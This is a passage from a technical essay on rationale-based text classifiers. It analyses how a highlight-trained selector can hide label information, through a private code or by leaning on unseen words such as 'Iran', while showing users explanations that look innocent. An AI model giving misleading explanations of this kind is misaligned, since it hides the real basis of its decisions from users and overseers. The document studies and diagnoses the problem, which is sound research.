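The first factor is the probability of label y given the text x. The second is the probability that an annotator defending that label produces the highlight h. They used the second factor to train a better classifier and dropped it when classifying new reviews.

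A selector has to predict the highlight without knowing the label, so the probabilities for the different labels have to be added together:

P(h | x) = Σ_y P(y | x) P(h | x, y)

The highlight loss trains the selector to match this distribution one word at a time. The ideal probability for word t is

p_t = Σ_y P(y | x) P(h_t = 1 | x, y)

Take the review that calls a book holder sturdy but too expensive. Suppose an annotator defending a positive label marks "sturdy" with probability 0.8 and the complaint about the price with probability 0.1. For an annotator defending a negative label, the probabilities are 0.05 and 0.7. The selector's ideal probabilities then depend on how likely the rest of the review makes a positive label:

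| Probability of a positive label | Probability of selecting "sturdy" | Probability of selecting the complaint |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.73 | 0.16 |
| 0.3 | 0.28 | 0.52 |

With a cut-off of 0.5, the selector picks "sturdy" in the first case and the complaint in the second. It has to estimate the label from the whole text, even though it is trained only on highlights and its loss doesn't include the label.

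In film reviews, the words annotators mark depend on the label. Zaidan and Eisner fitted one weight for how strongly annotators favour words that support the given verdict and another for how strongly they avoid words that support the opposite verdict, and both weights were positive. If annotators marked the same words whatever the label, the formula would reduce to P(h | x) and there would be no need to infer the label. A selector can imitate highlighting habits unrelated to the verdict, such as extending a highlight to the end of a phrase, without passing on anything about the label.

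*LIREx* (2020) provides some evidence that highlight predictors infer the label. Its highlight predictor receives the two sentences and a candidate label, so it can learn P(h | x, y) directly. When the sentences contained no obvious evidence for the given label, it tended to pick words related to the correct label. The paper describes this behaviour as desirable, but it also means that the network had learned to recognise the correct label from the text and used it to choose words, even when given a different one.

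### "Iran" and "disappointed"

Jacovi and Goldberg use the example review of the film about Iran to show how a highlight-trained selector could mislead. Suppose "Iran" is a stronger sign of a negative review in the training data than "disappointed", which also appears in phrases like "not disappointed". Annotators would avoid giving "Iran" as a reason because it would look prejudiced. The selector can therefore respond to "Iran" but highlight "disappointed". The model wrongly labels the review negative, and the user sees what looks like an innocent misreading of one word. Changing "Iran" to "Hawaii" would change the label to positive.

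The selector's choice of a word can add information about the label beyond the word itself. Suppose 100 reviews contain "disappointed". Fifty are about Iran, of which 45 are negative, and fifty are about Hawaii, of which 15 are negative. A review containing the word therefore has a 60% chance of being negative. If the selector picks "disappointed" only in the reviews about Iran, a review where it picks the word has a 90% chance of being negative. The extra 30 percentage points come from the country, which the user never sees. This meets Puli and colleagues' definition of encoding, because learning that the selector picked the word changes the probability of the label.

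The highlight loss can produce this selector without any influence from the predictor. Suppose annotators mark "disappointed" in 90% of the negative reviews and 10% of the positive ones, and never mark a country. The ideal probability of selecting the word is then

Iran: 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

Hawaii: 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.34

With a cut-off of 0.5, the selector picks "disappointed" in every review about Iran and in none about Hawaii. The table compares it with a simpler selector that ignores the country and gives the word the same probability, 0.58, in all 100 reviews. The loss and F1 are for this one word.

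| | Ignores the country | Uses the country |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews in which it picks "disappointed" | 100 | 50 |
| Highlight loss | 0.68 | 0.56 |
| Token F1 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Share of those reviews that are negative | 60% | 90% |

In this example, the selector that encodes hidden information has both the lower loss and the higher overlap with human highlights, so making the selections more plausible makes the problem worse.

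Training the selector and predictor separately doesn't remove the hidden information here. The annotators highlight "disappointed" in 54 negative reviews and 4 positive ones, so a predictor trained on their highlights learns that the word indicates a negative review with 93% probability (54/58). The selector then passes it the word only in reviews about Iran, where a negative label is right 90% of the time. The two networks have never influenced each other, but both learned from the annotators that a highlighted "disappointed" usually supports a negative label.

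The size of the effect depends on how ambiguous the selected words are. If a word appears almost only in negative reviews, the selector's choice of that word adds little information beyond the word itself. When a review contains evidence on both sides, the choice can add much more.

### Label information in the highlights themselves

How much the human highlights reveal depends largely on the annotators' instructions. In *e-SNLI*, Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018) gave annotators two sentences and the correct label, and asked them to highlight the words essential for that label. The researchers required at least one highlight in the first sentence for entailment and contradiction, but prohibited highlights there for neutral pairs to emphasise that neutrality depends on what the second sentence adds.

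This rule makes neutral pairs easy to recognise from the mask. If the first sentence has no highlighted words, the label is neutral. Someone who saw only the mask would get every neutral pair right and could guess between entailment and contradiction for the rest. With equally common labels, that gives an accuracy of at least

1/3 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 2/3

compared with 1/3 by chance. In information terms, the mask reveals at least 0.92 of the 1.58 bits needed to identify the label. The true figures are probably higher, because the amount of highlighting also differs. Carton and colleagues found that highlights covered close to 40% of the words in entailment pairs but only 16% in neutral pairs.

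In one of the dataset's pairs, the first sentence describes a child laughing in a swing while a woman stands behind her. The second is "A young mother is playing with her daughter in a swing". The pair is neutral because the woman may not be the child's mother. An annotator might sensibly highlight "mother" and "daughter", but a predictor that receives these words and nothing from the first sentence can output "neutral" without comparing the two sentences.

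No published study appears to have measured how well human masks alone predict the label. *What to Learn, and How* reports the closest result. A BERT classifier trained on both full texts and human highlights reached nearly 100% accuracy on e-SNLI from the highlighted words, while an ordinary BERT classifier reached 89.7% from the full text. The paper attributes the higher score to "label leakage", probably caused by the different instructions for each label. The leakage remained even though the other words were deleted and the gaps closed. Camburu and colleagues also trained a network to predict the label from the annotators' written explanations alone, and it was right 96.8% of the time. Those explanations are full sentences, so they can reveal more than highlights do.

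Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023), in *Don't be fooled*, prove that part of a text can predict the label better than the whole text if whoever or whatever chooses the part knows the correct label. In their example, a patient has a 55% chance of returning to hospital according to the full notes, but leaving out "denies" from "denies chest pain" could make the chance look like 80%. They discuss methods that score words for a chosen label, but the reasoning also applies to annotators who know the correct label.

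They also prove that a selection made from the text alone cannot, on average, predict the label better than the full text. A highlight-trained selector therefore cannot reproduce the annotators' knowledge of the label and can only pass on its own estimate. This is a problem for a predictor trained separately on human highlights, which identify neutral pairs perfectly. In use, an empty selection from the first sentence means only that the selector estimated the pair to be neutral, so the predictor may be far too confident. This could be one reason why the separately trained baseline from DeYoung and colleagues predicted e-SNLI labels much less well than their jointly trained model.

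WikiAttack has an even simpler code. Annotators highlighted personal attacks, so they marked almost nothing in comments without one, on average less than 5% of the words, compared with 35% in comments with an attack. A selector that imitates them will select little or nothing from a comment without an attack, and the predictor can use the empty selection to predict "no attack". This meets the definition of encoding, but it need not mislead anyone, because a user who knows that the selector is meant to pick out attacks will interpret an empty selection the same way. In e-SNLI, by contrast, a user is unlikely to know that a selection with no words from the first sentence means "neutral".

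Highlights do not always reveal the label, even for this kind of task. *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanation* (2023) describes a pair of sentences for which three annotators highlighted only "simile" and "metaphor" but gave three different labels, depending on how they understood the relationship between the two words. Annotators in the same study also agreed on labels while highlighting different words, which makes any label information encoded in the highlights noisier.

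MultiRC comes closest to highlights that are independent of the label. Each question has one set of highlights, shared by all its candidate answers. One passage says that Susan called all of her friends and that she has five. For the question of how many people Susan called, the candidate answers "five" and "three" have the same relevant sentences, although only "five" is true. P(h | x, y) therefore no longer depends on y. A selector that imitated these highlights exactly would give the predictor no information about whether an answer was true beyond the content of the sentences.

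Its choice would still signal to the predictor that these sentences answer the question. That can make the label more certain, so it may strictly count as encoding. But a user shown the same sentences would make the same assumption, so this is much less troubling than the code in e-SNLI.

### What each training scheme leaves open

The next table shows what each scheme rewards, based on analysis rather than experiments. "Separate" means both parts train on human highlights. In all three schemes, the selector reads the whole text.

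| How label information could pass | Separate | Joint, with highlight loss | Joint, without highlight loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The selector estimates the label and picks evidence for it | Open, because annotators do this too | Open, and both losses can reward it | Open, and the label loss can reward it |
| The selector copies habits that differ by label, as in e-SNLI | Open | Open | Not learned from annotators |
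| The two networks develop a private code | Closed | Restricted, but not closed | Open |
| The selector departs from the highlights in ways related to the label | Possible, but the predictor does not train on these departures | Open, and the label loss can reward them | No highlights to depart from |

If the developer trains the predictor on the selector's output instead, as in FRESH, the last entry for separate training changes, because the predictor can learn to use the selector's mistakes to predict the label if they are related to it. Training still doesn't push the selector to make more of these mistakes, because the selector never receives the label loss.

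With joint training, it matters how much freedom imperfect imitation leaves the selector. The highlight-trained model in *What to Learn, and How* found 76% of the highlighted words on e-SNLI, but only 48% of the words it picked were in the highlights. Such differences can be harmless. If an annotator marks "in a car" and the selector picks only "car", token F1 is just 0.5, although the selection keeps the main point. But the score would be the same if the selector dropped "in a" only for one label, and its choice of words could then reveal the label.

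The selector can signal the label even more easily with a borderline word. Suppose half of annotators would mark the word whatever the label, so its ideal probability is 0.5. The selector could give it 0.51 in reviews that seem favourable and 0.49 in the others. This raises the average highlight loss by only 0.0002, but with a cut-off of 0.5 it determines whether the predictor receives the word. One such word is enough to distinguish two labels. If training draws masks at random, as in the original jointly trained model, the predictor would receive the word about equally often in both kinds of review, so such a small shift would reveal almost nothing. A clear signal, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, would add about 0.51 to the highlight loss for each text.

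In long texts, even a conspicuous code can add little to the training loss. The joint loss in *What to Learn, and How* divides the highlight loss by the number of tokens. Raising the probability of one rarely marked word from 0.1, where its highlight loss is lowest, to 0.9 adds 1.76 to the total, but only 0.005 after division by 336, the average length of a MultiRC text. With a highlight weight of 1, this change would reduce the joint loss whenever it lowered the label loss by more than 0.005. Increasing the weight penalizes a private code more heavily, but it also trains the selector more strongly to copy any label information in the highlights.

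A developer could avoid some of this by predicting highlights for every candidate label and passing them all to the predictor. For the book holder, the predictor would receive both "sturdy" and the complaint about the price, so the selector would not have to choose between them. The behaviour of the highlight predictor in *LIREx* suggests this would only partly solve the problem, because words chosen for a wrong label may still point to the correct one.

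### What existing experiments can tell

No published study appears to have tested a highlight-trained selector for encoding. Jacovi and Goldberg ran mask-only probes on jointly trained models and FRESH, but did not mention highlight supervision. Puli and colleagues tested REAL-X and explanations written by Llama 3. Jain and colleagues used varying amounts of highlight supervision to train both FRESH and the jointly trained model. Those models would have been ideal to probe, but the team compared only how well they predicted the label.

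*What to Learn, and How* contains an indirect check. It reports the accuracy of jointly trained predictors on their own selectors' choices and on human highlights. If a predictor depended heavily on a private code in its selector's choices, its accuracy should fall when human highlights replace them.

| Dataset | Highlight loss | Accuracy with the selector's choices | Accuracy with human highlights |
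|---|---|---|---|
| MultiRC | No | 67.2% | 71.2% |
| MultiRC | Yes | 67.0% | 70.8% |
| FEVER | No | 88.3% | 88.7% |
| FEVER | Yes | 90.7% | 91.1% |
| e-SNLI | No | 88.9% | 85.0% |
| e-SNLI | Yes | 87.8% | 89.4% |

Accuracy fell only for the e-SNLI model trained without highlights. That drop could come from breaking a private code or from selections that were unfamiliar to the predictor. On MultiRC, where the highlights do not separate true answers from false ones, accuracy rose by about four percentage points with or without highlight supervision, which is evidence that neither version depended heavily on a private code. However, the predictors had first trained on full texts, which may have taught them to use the words' meaning before any code could develop.

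The check cannot detect the problem in the "Iran" example, because the predictor learns to interpret "disappointed" the same way from human highlights as from the selector. On e-SNLI, human highlights may even raise accuracy because they reveal the label.

MultiRC allows a more direct test that needs no new annotation. A developer can change only the candidate answer for a given passage and question, then compare the selector's masks. Human highlights would not change, so any change in the masks is a departure from imitation that could carry label information. The developer could remove the most direct route for this information by hiding the candidate answer from the selector. The masks might still signal the correct answer to the question, but they could no longer signal whether the particular answer given to the predictor was true or false.
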